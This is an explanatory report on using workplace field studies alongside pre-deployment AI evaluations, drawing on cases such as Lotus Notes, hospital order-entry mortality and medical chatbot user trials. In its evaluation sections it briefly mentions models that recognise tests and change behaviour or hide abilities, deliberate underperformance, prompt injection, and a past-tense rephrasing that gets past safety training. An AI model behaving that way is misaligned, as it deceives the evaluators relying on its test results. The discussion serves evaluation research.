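# Contextual inquiry of workplaces as a complement to pre-deployment evaluation of AI systems

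## What model evaluations measure and what a contextual inquiry studies

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an AI developer tests what a model can do and how it behaves before releasing it. For a contextual inquiry, a researcher visits a workplace that uses a computer system and studies the system together with the people who work with it, their employer's rules, and the training and help they get. The approach comes from the research field of social informatics. Rob Kling, an American professor of information systems, and several colleagues gave the field its name in 1996. The approach is older than today's AI models, and its clearest example concerns office software from around 1990.

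Evaluators study a model, which is more or less the same for every customer. Researchers use contextual inquiry to study how people and machines work together at one employer, and this may be quite different at the next.

### Testing before release

Developers report much of their testing in a system card, a long document released with a major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model from July of that year, opens with its pre-deployment evaluations, starting with tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling severe risks. These include capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do by giving it a fixed set of problems and scoring its answers. Anthropic judged Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new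 worrying tendencies.

Fixed tests become less informative as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests for dangerous skills, so Anthropic no longer treats those tests as enough. Anthropic adds tabletop exercises, attacks by expert testers and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get on a dangerous task with the model's help. Uplift trials do include people, but they work on a task the tester chose, outside their ordinary jobs.

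Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. In one system card, Anthropic reports results on requests that break its rules, harmless requests the model should not refuse, ambiguous requests, long conversations, child safety, political bias and questions that rest on a false premise. Anthropic also used an automated assessment to check Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, for deception and cooperation with users who meant harm.

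In adversarial testing, the tester tries to make the model misbehave. A common method is prompt injection, in which the tester hides an instruction in a web page or file that the model will read while doing a job for someone else, and checks whether the model obeys it. The same Anthropic card covers attacks in coding, browsing and general computer use by attackers who adapt their methods to the model's defences.

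Developers do most of this testing themselves, and governments do some. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), and it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Its access depends on their goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The American scheme for testing models' hacking skills, which the White House settled in August, is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Some customers also ran their own tests on Fable 5 before its launch, which is probably the closest that pre-deployment evaluation comes to a workplace.

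Developers use these tests to decide how to release a model, which is often more than a yes-or-no choice. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, without those safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic did much the same with version 5.1. The developer sorts customers by how far it trusts them with dangerous abilities, without considering how a particular hospital trains its clerks.

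The International AI Safety Report of 2026 warned that tests before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to the CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. One reason is that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, a finding from the same report that AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* highlights. Better tests might fix that, but even if a model behaved in every office exactly as it did in the laboratory, evaluators would still not know what the people there would do with it.

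### Social informatics

Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, defined the field as the interdisciplinary study of the design, uses and consequences of information technologies, in a way that "takes into account their interaction with institutional and cultural contexts". Kling compared it to urban studies and gerontology, which are also defined by a topic rather than a method. Researchers had been doing such work for about 25 years under various labels, publishing in separate journals and not reading one another's work. They settled on "social informatics" after a workshop at UCLA because it was, Kling wrote, "the least offensive alternative of the group". Because the definition requires attention to context, a survey that only counts how many people use the Internet for some purpose falls outside the field, although researchers in the field may find its numbers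 useful.

Much of the early research examined whether computers would make office work better or worse, and whether they would concentrate power at the top of an organisation or spread it out. The studies kept finding both. Clerks on average benefited less from computerisation than professionals did, yet secretaries sometimes gained more than the workers, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies. Kling concluded that researchers were asking the wrong question. They assumed that a technology has an effect of its own that is the same in every setting, and careful reviews of the evidence did not support that assumption.

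A finding that outcomes vary is of little use unless someone can say when each one occurs. *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change* (Kling, 2000) gives an example where this was possible. In the 1970s, Kling and colleagues studied computing in American city governments. In some cities, a professional manager's office or a central finance department kept strong control over computing, and the technical staff often sat in one central unit. In others, the police or the planners ran their own systems with their own staff. The systems tended to strengthen whichever group controlled them, for instance in arguments over the city's annual budget. Someone who knew who held power before the computers came could have predicted fairly well who would hold it afterwards.

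Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014), in *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*, trace this dependence on context back to the field's earliest studies. They also say that a common vocabulary and common conclusions largely connect work in the field. This is slightly uncomfortable, since it suggests that people join the field by already agreeing that context matters. Researchers can guard against this by naming the condition that makes the difference, as the city study did, so that others can look for a place where the prediction fails.

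To help with that, Kling treats a computer system in use as a socio-technical system, an interdependent whole with both social and technical parts. Kling's list of the parts runs:

- people, in their various roles and relationships with one another and with the rest of the system;
- hardware, such as computers and network equipment;
- software, from operating systems to application programs;
- techniques, for which Kling's examples are management science models and voting schemes;
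- support resources, meaning training, support and help;
- information structures, which take in the content, the people who provide it, and rules and norms about who may use the system and how.

Pre-deployment evaluation deals with the software and touches on the hardware and techniques. It examines the system's material properties: its error rate, speed, interface and default settings. The employer's written rules belong under information structures. The list has no separate entry for pay and promotion, although they matter a great deal in Kling's own cases. They can reasonably be grouped with the rules, so in this report "organisational policy" means an employer's rules, targets and incentives.

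Kling insisted that these parts depend on one another, so an inventory cannot show a system's value. His earlier paper *Behind the Terminal* (1993) describes an imaginary university department with 45 small computers of two makes and two laser printers. The printers work with the office staff's Apple machines, but some programs on the professors' IBM machines cannot use them, even though the inventory suggests that everyone can print high-quality documents. Replacing old dot-matrix printers with more laser printers would look like an improvement for the whole department but would leave some professors able to print less than before. Kling uses the term "direct substitution" for the mistake of assuming that a better component brings the same gain to everyone who uses it. Anyone who infers from a model's higher test score that an office will run better is making the same assumption.

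### Two meanings of "contextual inquiry"

Kling used the phrase "contextual inquiry" for a way of asking questions. In response to the claim that the Web will give the public better information, Kling asked when it will, under what conditions, for whom and for what. The claim makes no distinction between a patient who looks things up to choose a doctor, and then trusts that doctor more, and one who looks things up to avoid doctors.

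Software designers also use "contextual inquiry" to name an interview technique. *Apprenticing With the Customer* (Beyer and Holtzblatt, 1995) describes nine years of taking teams of engineers, writers and marketing staff to watch customers work. The visitor acts like an apprentice, watching the customer do the job and asking about it as it happens. *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* (1997) summarizes the method as going where the customer works, observing, and talking about the work. The purpose is to find out what a new product should do, and a session usually covers one person's work. Beyer and Holtzblatt have not found that the team needs an expert in field research, though they grant that such a specialist would also bring knowledge of work and social structure.

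From here on, "contextual inquiry" means what Kling meant by it, the whole study of a system in a workplace. A "contextual interview" is a single session of the Beyer and Holtzblatt kind, which lasts about two hours. A contextual inquiry normally includes several of these interviews, along with other work such as reading the employer's documents and sitting in on meetings.

### Lotus Notes in two consulting firms

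Lotus Notes was a program for sharing messages, documents and discussions across an organisation. In 1989 Price Waterhouse, a large consulting firm, bought 10,000 copies. Its head of information systems had noticed that a team in Boston might be working on the same problem as a team in Toronto or San Francisco, with no easy way for either to learn from the other. Notes would let them store and share what they knew. The head of information systems thought the program so powerful that people would take it up without persuasion, and that showing them examples might limit their imagination.

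Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, followed the arrival of Notes in one office between February and June 1991. The study calls the firm "Alpha Corporation", and Kling identifies it as Price Waterhouse. Orlikowski held 91 interviews of about an hour each, watched meetings and training classes, and read office documents. The consultants took to e-mail with enthusiasm, but they hardly shared their expertise, which was what the firm had bought Notes for.

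Kling's explanation starts with the cost of learning Notes, which took 20 to 30 hours. The firm billed its consultants' time to clients at about $150 an hour, expected junior consultants to bill nearly all of theirs, and had no account to which they could charge training. So a junior consultant who wanted to learn Notes had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the training, or give up evenings and weekends. (One manager or senior consultant in Orlikowski's study spoke of fifteen hours, which would still come to $2,250.) Junior consultants also had little job security, since firms of this kind reviewed them every two years and dismissed about half at each of the first few reviews.

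Other groups in the firm used Notes differently. Partners, whose jobs were secure, explored it a little. Technical staff used it to share solutions to problems. Tax specialists in Washington used it to send out their advice, partly to show the rest of the firm that their office was valuable. The technical staff are the weakest evidence, since many of them simply liked new software. Partners and junior consultants are a better comparison because they did broadly the same kind of work. The partners, who were older, used Notes more than the junior consultants did, the opposite of what people would expect if they think the young take naturally to computers.

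Kling emphasizes the billing rules. Orlikowski gave at least as much space to a simpler problem. Many people had no idea what Notes was, and one asked whether it was a new version of the spreadsheet 1-2-3. The office offered up to four hours of classes, which taught the program's functions but not what a group might do with it. Rivalry also mattered. Junior consultants were competing for a few promotions, and one told Orlikowski that putting knowledge into a shared database meant losing power. A training account would have paid for the lessons but would not have reduced this rivalry. All of these causes probably contributed, but a study of one office over five months cannot show how much each one mattered.

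Ernst & Young, a rival firm, also used Notes, and organised people around it. Kling, drawing on a 1997 case study by Thomas Davenport, reports that the firm set up a Center for Business Knowledge and, by that year, 22 networks of consultants who shared a specialism across offices. In each network, a consultant who knew the subject worked half-time, on a short assignment, to write up lessons from recent projects, press colleagues for their own, and prune the databases. Contributing to Notes was this consultant's job, so the question of which client to charge did not arise in the same way. *Knowledge Management at Ernst & Young* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) describes the firm's knowledge system as the result of a six-year effort.

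The comparison is poorly controlled, because Orlikowski saw Notes in its first months at one firm and Davenport saw the other firm's arrangements six years later. Kling also gives no figures for how much Ernst & Young's consultants used the databases, and acknowledges that practice at both firms may have changed since. The contrast between groups inside Price Waterhouse is firmer evidence because the firm and the date are the same.

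Even if Lotus had run every test it could devise on Notes before selling it, the results could not have predicted that the two firms would fare differently, because both were buying the same program. A good usability test might well have produced the figure of 20 to 30 hours, which is half of Kling's sum. The other half, the hourly rate and the missing account, came from Price Waterhouse's own rules. Even a contextual interview could have missed those rules. A researcher who sat beside a junior consultant for two hours might have seen no use of Notes beyond e-mail, and would have had to ask about time sheets to learn why.

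Kling found a similar pattern in two scientific journals that started on the Web in 1997. One, in artificial intelligence, had an editorial board of established researchers and put each submission through three months of signed public discussion. It accepted five articles in its first year and received eight more in the next. The other, in cognitive and brain sciences, had no editors. Its founder wrote software that formatted each article and counted anonymous readers' votes. The software worked, but none of the roughly 100 senior scientists the founder invited to contribute submitted an article. The journals differed in design as well as in the people behind them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Notes case, where the program was the same.

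Both stories are about people not using a system. In the Notes case, Price Waterhouse lost some of the value of its licences, but the office that Orlikowski studied still gained a modern network of computers and printers. People who evaluate AI models worry mostly about harm from use, and the Notes case has no examples of that. It is good evidence that an employer's rules can decide whether staff take up a system. A billing rule that leaves staff no time to learn a program might also leave them no time to check an AI model's output, but the evidence for that has to come from workplaces where people did use the system.

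## Deciding whether a field study is needed

A contextual inquiry can take months and needs an employer who is willing to let a researcher in, so it is worth doing only when less demanding methods would miss the harm. To decide, an evaluator can ask whether the harm would change if the same system were used in a different organisation. If the system would do the same damage at every employer, the developer can look for the cause before release. But testing the system alone cannot distinguish an employer where it would do damage from one where it would do none.

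The two firms that bought Lotus Notes differed in this way, but the worst outcome there was a disappointing purchase. Several children's hospitals bought the same drug-ordering software as each other, and in their case patients could have died.

### How to apply the test

A useful first step is to write down a linking mechanism, which is a stated path from what a system does, through how people use it, to an outcome. For example, an AI model that summarises medical records sometimes leaves out an allergy. A doctor who reads only the summary prescribes the wrong drug, the pharmacist does not notice, and the patient has a reaction. The developer can measure how often the model leaves out an allergy, but whether the doctor opens the full record depends on what the hospital expects and how many minutes it allows for each patient. Whether the pharmacist notices depends partly on staffing. The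 hospital could prevent the harm at either point, and a field study could find out whether it does. If no employer's rules, staffing or training could make a difference, a field study would probably be a waste of time.

Organisations have different rates of harm before a system arrives, so a field study needs to compare how much those rates change afterwards. Let h₀(A) be the rate of harm in organisation A before the system and h₁(A) the rate afterwards. The system's apparent effect in A is h₁(A) − h₀(A), which can be compared with h₁(B) − h₀(B) in organisation B. A hospital that takes the sickest children will have more deaths than its neighbour whatever software it buys, and comparing only h₁(A) with h₁(B) would wrongly attribute the extra deaths to the software.

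Someone also has to decide what "fixed" means, because few employers use a product exactly as it comes. They write templates and switch off features, and with an AI model they also add standing instructions and connect it to their own files. It seems best to count those choices as part of the organisation that makes them, which AI researchers call the deployer, and to count only what the developer supplies to everyone as the system.

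### Order entry in three children's hospitals

With computerised physician order entry, doctors type orders for drugs and tests into a computer, which can check them for mistakes. Many American hospitals bought such systems after the Institute of Medicine published a report on medical errors in 1999. The children's hospitals in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford all chose a Cerner product and started using it in 2002, 2003 and 2007 respectively, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Longhurst.

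In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the system at Pittsburgh had reduced deaths. They looked back at 1,942 children transferred to the hospital for specialised care in the 13 months before installation and the five months after it. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) to 6.57% (36 of 548). After the researchers adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55), compared with about 2.4 times before adjustment. Since adjustment made the ratio larger, the later children were probably not sicker, at least on the factors the researchers measured.

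*CODE PINK* (The Hospitalist, 2006) points out that an earlier study at the same hospital had found that drugs harmed fewer patients after the installation. The hospital had bought the software to prevent that kind of harm, so if it had tracked nothing else, it would have had good reason to call the project a success.

Most of the explanations for the deaths involve delay. Before the change, staff could write orders while a child was still on the way. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered in the computer. A nurse then had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to process it before anyone could give the drug. The hospital also lacked working order sets, which group the usual orders for a condition, so doctors took longer to enter orders. The Hospitalist adds that the new routine took doctors and nurses away from the bedside and that the computers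 sometimes seemed to freeze.

Joseph Carcillo, one of the paper's main authors, put much of the blame on the software. In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), a news report on the findings, he said that an order which once took seconds could now take 10 to 20 clicks. While the pharmacist was working on one order, the doctor could not enter another. He thought Cerner had designed the system for general wards and that it could not work for children who need many drugs fast. But he also described a rule that every drug now had to go through the computer, where nurses had once been able to get drugs immediately from a dispensing machine near the bed. He expected that if anyone asked for an exception in emergencies, the hospital would answer that it might as well not have the system.

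Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, put more weight on the hospital. Their letter lists five changes that came together:

- staff could not send orders until the child had arrived and someone had registered the admission;
- the hospital moved the dispensing of drugs from a satellite pharmacy to a central one;
- nurses and doctors were further apart while doctors wrote orders;
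- doctors entered orders on a computer;
- staff across the hospital took on different roles to support the system.

Only the fourth change is the software itself. The hospital made all of these changes almost at once because it installed the system everywhere in six days.

If Carcillo was right that the technology cannot work for such patients, other hospitals with the same product should have seen deaths rise too. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared mortality in Seattle's 20-bed intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after installation. Across 2,533 admissions, mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%. The standardised mortality ratio, which divides actual deaths by the number expected given how ill the children were, fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Among the 284 children who came from other hospitals, the group most like Pittsburgh's,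 mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. None of these falls was statistically significant, but none of the measures rose, even when the researchers counted only the first five months after installation, as Han and colleagues had done. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited "careful design, build, implementation, and support".

The Seattle percentages for transferred children correspond to 12 deaths among 125 before and 10 among 159 after, an odds ratio of about 0.63. Pittsburgh's unadjusted odds ratio was roughly 3.9 times as large (95% range about 1.4 to 10), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two hospitals.

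The outcome was better still at Stanford, where Longhurst and eight co-authors reported in 2010 that mortality across the 303-bed hospital fell by 20% after adjustment, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%. They compared 80,063 discharges before the installation with 17,432 in the 18 months after it, and estimated that about 36 fewer children had died. Stanford's project had begun one month after the Pittsburgh paper came out, and because of that paper the hospital included deaths among the 32 indicators it reported to its board. It also timed urgent orders from request to result, and found that drugs, X-rays and laboratory tests all arrived sooner than before. Harm from drugs did not change significantly. Longhurst, who was in charge of the implementation, told Healthcare Innovation that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". Someone in that role might be expected to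 say so, but the timings support the claim.

### Weaknesses of the before-and-after comparisons

A before-and-after study measures the software's effect together with the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) acknowledges that Stanford had other projects under way to improve care, and California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds* says these included staffing changes. At Pittsburgh, the five changes came so close together that no analysis of death rates could separate their effects. Han and colleagues said that their design could not establish cause and effect.

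The length of follow-up matters too. Pittsburgh's five months ran from October to March, when more children may be seriously ill, but mortality was still higher than in the same months of the year before. Longhurst says the extra deaths all fell in the first three months. If so, a study with 13 months of follow-up would have found a much smaller increase, and one that started counting in the fourth month might have found none.

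The patients also differed. Pittsburgh's children went to any part of the hospital, while Seattle's were all in intensive care, which is why their death rate was higher from the start. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven specialists to comment on the two studies and concluded that the studies were "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory. The rough calculation above accounts for chance and different starting death rates, but not for differences in the patients.

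The system was not strictly constant either. Longhurst said that Stanford had customised Cerner's product "a tremendous amount". The comparison is still valid if those changes count as the hospital's own work, but a reader who counts them as part of the software could say that Stanford was running a different system.

The contrast rules out two simple explanations. The first is that order entry is dangerous for very sick children wherever a hospital installs it. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) reports that, as in Seattle, mortality did not rise among critically ill children and newborns at Montefiore Medical Center. Nine of 374 died after the installation (2.41%), against 29 of 917 before it (3.16%), and the study had about a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase it was designed to detect.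 The second is that hospitals caused harm by introducing the system too quickly. Stanford also switched everything on at once, a "big-bang" implementation according to *Finally some good news about CPOE* in Today's Hospitalist, without harming its patients.

Perhaps the best comparison is between the Pittsburgh hospital before and after its staff responded to the rise in deaths. According to Healthcare Innovation, they worked out why deaths had risen and reversed the rise. The hospital was the same in both periods and, as far as anyone reports, so was the product. But people get faster at any new system with practice, so some of the improvement might have come anyway.

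This evidence shows that testers could not have predicted the Pittsburgh deaths from the software alone, but not how much each rule contributed. The hospital's records revealed the deaths, and the likely reasons came from people who had worked there and knew when a doctor could place an order. A contextual inquiry would have looked for the same information, ideally in the first week.

### The evaluation gap

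The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The report gives several causes, and visiting a workplace would help with only some of them.

Some tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. A model may reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health service and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces much of this kind of failure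 to the exam-like format. Five newer models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when replying to natural messages than when picking from fixed options. A developer should fix flaws like these by improving the test before anyone starts negotiating with a hospital over a field study.

Even a sound test may not predict what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues cite models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about the same on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. They infer that some harms appear only in deployment. The example isn't ideal, since a developer who thought to measure those errors could do so in the laboratory. They argue more persuasively that to know the risk in practice, someone has to look at how different users deal with the system and what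 happens as a result.

The remaining cause is that nobody can think of every way a system might fail. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training. Field studies help a little, because people at work do things no tester would have imagined, but a researcher at one site sees only what the people there do.

Bengio and colleagues call testing under real working conditions "field-testing" and note that some researchers recommend it as a complement to model evaluation. Several methods fall between a model test and a full contextual inquiry. Each adds something that the cheaper ones leave out, so it makes sense to choose the cheapest one that covers every step of the linking mechanism.

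### Tests with recruited users

The easiest thing to add to a pre-deployment evaluation is a human user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

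When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly searched the Internet or relied on what they knew, did just as well at choosing what to do, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models.

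In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user add more symptoms later. About half of the correct suggestions that the models did make were missing from participants' final answers. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

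*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients first say and the information a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an old study of 80 new outpatients, doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and history alone.

Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants. Neither reliably predicted how people did, so a developer who wants to know what users will do has to recruit some. The first substitute was to score the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. These scores had little relation to users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The second was to have another language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant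 condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they found different scenarios difficult.

The three models in the study are now old, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether better ones would help real users or only widen the gap. Results with doctors are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI on its own.

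A test of this kind includes users but does not reproduce the conditions of their work. Bean's participants were at home, pretending to be ill, and could take as much time as they liked. A clinic receptionist might use the same model while answering the phone, with a queue of callers, a script to follow and a target for the length of each call. Recruiting more participants would not reproduce any of these working conditions.

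### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST, the American standards agency, has tried to combine several kinds of test in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the programme's pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), planning a meal to suit someone's diet (Meal Planner), and planning a trip (Pathfinder). The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious ones. A plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

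Each application went through the same stages. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed list of three to eight prompts. In red teaming, people tested it adversarially. In field testing, ordinary people used it for as long as they wanted and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators read the 508 resulting conversations and judged what had gone wrong. This was difficult, and they answered "unable to determine" 111 of the 741 times they had to say whether an application had broken a rule.

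NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where a higher score means more risk.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Field testing made application A look riskier than model testing had, and application C much less risky. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, because the field score also includes testers' opinions and extra questions for the annotators. But on the five annotator questions used in both stages, A's score still rises from 0.72 to 2.13 and C's still falls from 6.30 to 2.84. Application B's score rises only from 2.29 to 2.88 on those questions, so most of the increase in its full field score came from the testers' opinions and the extra questions.

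The prompts may explain C's result. NIST's eight fixed requests for the Meal Planner all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and some involved a vegetarian, a guest with coeliac disease or a cook who wanted the food "the more raw, the better". People planning meals around their own diets probably asked for easier things. If so, the model test exaggerated the everyday risk but also found a weakness that might matter a great deal to a family with an allergy.

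NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each did a different task. The examples also come from a pilot, and NIST decided after testing which questions should count towards the scores. They are good evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree in either direction, but they give only a poor estimate of how often.

The definition of context in NIST's glossary includes the "organizational environments" in which people use a product. The field testers had no such environment, so they had no employer whose policy they might break and no help desk to call. Their instructions began "Suppose you want to", and the questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the meal, not whether they had cooked it. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes the set-up as an environment that simulates deployment. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning such evaluations.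 An evaluator could, in principle, add some office rules to the simulation, but would first have to find out from a real office which rules matter.

### A live pilot in Amsterdam

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city's welfare department tried Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications to be checked for mistakes or fraud. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The city's team reweighted the training data until this bias had largely disappeared in tests. In 2023 they ran the corrected model on real applications as they came in, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

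The team got this result despite checking carefully for bias before the pilot, because past cases did not give them enough information about the next people to apply. Recruiting volunteers would not have helped either, because the problem came from who applied to the city for money and what their files contained. A live pilot can catch this kind of problem, but it exposes some real applicants to the harm and is less useful for explaining what it finds. One city's pilot also cannot show whether the same model would have done better in Rotterdam, with different applicants and rules.

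### Where model tests must come first

Everything so far assumes that someone can wait until people are using the system. For some harms, waiting would be indefensible. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the first sign of harm might be an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give such help, and released them with extra safeguards. They did not wait for evidence from use, and it is hard to see how they could have. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them.

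The fixed-system test leads to the same conclusion, because a model's dangerous capabilities are present wherever it is used. Someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a power company's network is not working under a deployer's training policy and will not invite a researcher to watch. Capability evaluations, adversarial testing and uplift trials are the right tools for finding these capabilities, and they have to come before release.

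Model tests are also better suited to finding rare failures. If a failure happens with probability p each time someone uses the system, independently of the other times, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n uses without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. A researcher who conducts 40 contextual interviews and watches 25 uses of a model in each has seen 1,000 uses. If none goes wrong, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure, which is feasible for an automated test but not for a team of fieldworkers.

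An automated test of three million prompts supports a claim about those prompts, but real use may differ from them. Models that recognise a test can also hide a dangerous ability, which a visit to an accountancy firm would not uncover. A weak test for weapons knowledge calls for a stronger test, along with safeguards in case that test is wrong.

Organisations' decisions affect some kinds of misuse. A laboratory decides which of its staff can use a model without safeguards, and an electricity company decides how quickly to repair a known flaw in its software. A field study could show whether they do what they promised. This is useful once a developer has established how dangerous the model is, but it does not justify releasing the model before then.

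Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may mean adopting measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may allow people to come to harm. The right balance depends on whether the harm can be undone. If someone is monitoring a hospital's orders and finds that they are slow, the hospital can change the rule the same afternoon. When a harm is irreversible, a developer has to act on model tests, even though they are imperfect.

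### The cheapest method for each harm

The methods below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A deployer's records don't quite fit this order, because they are inexpensive to review but exist only once people are using the system.

| Harm | Cheapest method able to find it | Why a cheaper method would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has knowledge that could help someone make a weapon | Capability evaluation before release | None is cheaper, and waiting for use is unacceptable |
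| The model fails dangerously once in a million uses | Automated model testing in very large numbers | A short list of prompts is unlikely to trigger the failure |
| The model obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file | Adversarial testing | Ordinary test questions contain no attack |
| A novice gets much further on a dangerous task with the model's help | Uplift trial under controlled conditions | A test of the model alone does not show what a novice can do with its answers |
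| People leave out symptoms, or ignore a correct suggestion | Test with recruited users, as in Bean and colleagues | Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict what people did |
| A model that seemed fair on past cases is unfair to new applicants | Live pilot, with a check on who is wrongly flagged | Old files and volunteers do not represent the next applicants |
| More patients die after an installation | The hospital's own records, with another hospital for comparison | A count of drug errors can improve while deaths rise |
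| Treatment comes late because of a rule about when staff may place orders | Contextual inquiry at one workplace | Recruited users have no such rule, and records show the delay without the reason |
| The same product does harm at one employer and none at another | Contextual inquiry at two or more workplaces | A single site gives nothing to compare |

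## Choosing sites so that the findings hold elsewhere

People who test models often object that a field study describes one workplace, and that the next may be quite different. They are right about many field studies. Researchers have to address this objection when they choose sites, because careful work at badly chosen sites will not answer it.

A site here means a workplace with one set of rules and one set of support resources. If a bank's head office writes the rules for forty branches, a researcher who visits ten of them sees ten groups of staff working under only one set of rules.

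### How many sites it takes to find a problem

Suppose a problem occurs at a share p of all the sites that use a system, and a researcher picks n of those sites at random. As with rare failures in a model test, the chance that none of the chosen sites has the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem occurs at one site in ten, a researcher who visits ten sites has a 65% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The researcher would need to visit 29 sites for a 95% chance.

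| Share of sites with the problem | Chance with 2 sites | Chance with 4 sites | Chance with 10 sites | Sites needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 25% | 44% | 68% | 94% | 11 |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 149 |

Few teams could visit 29 sites. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, a paper on sample sizes for interviews, cites a study in which the first 16 interviews were enough to identify the three most prominent themes at each of four sites. With 16 two-hour contextual interviews per site, 29 sites would take more than 900 hours, not including time to write up notes. Doing more interviews at fewer sites is no substitute, because n in this formula is the number of sites. Forty interviews at one hospital still give an n of 1, though they may reveal a great deal about that hospital.

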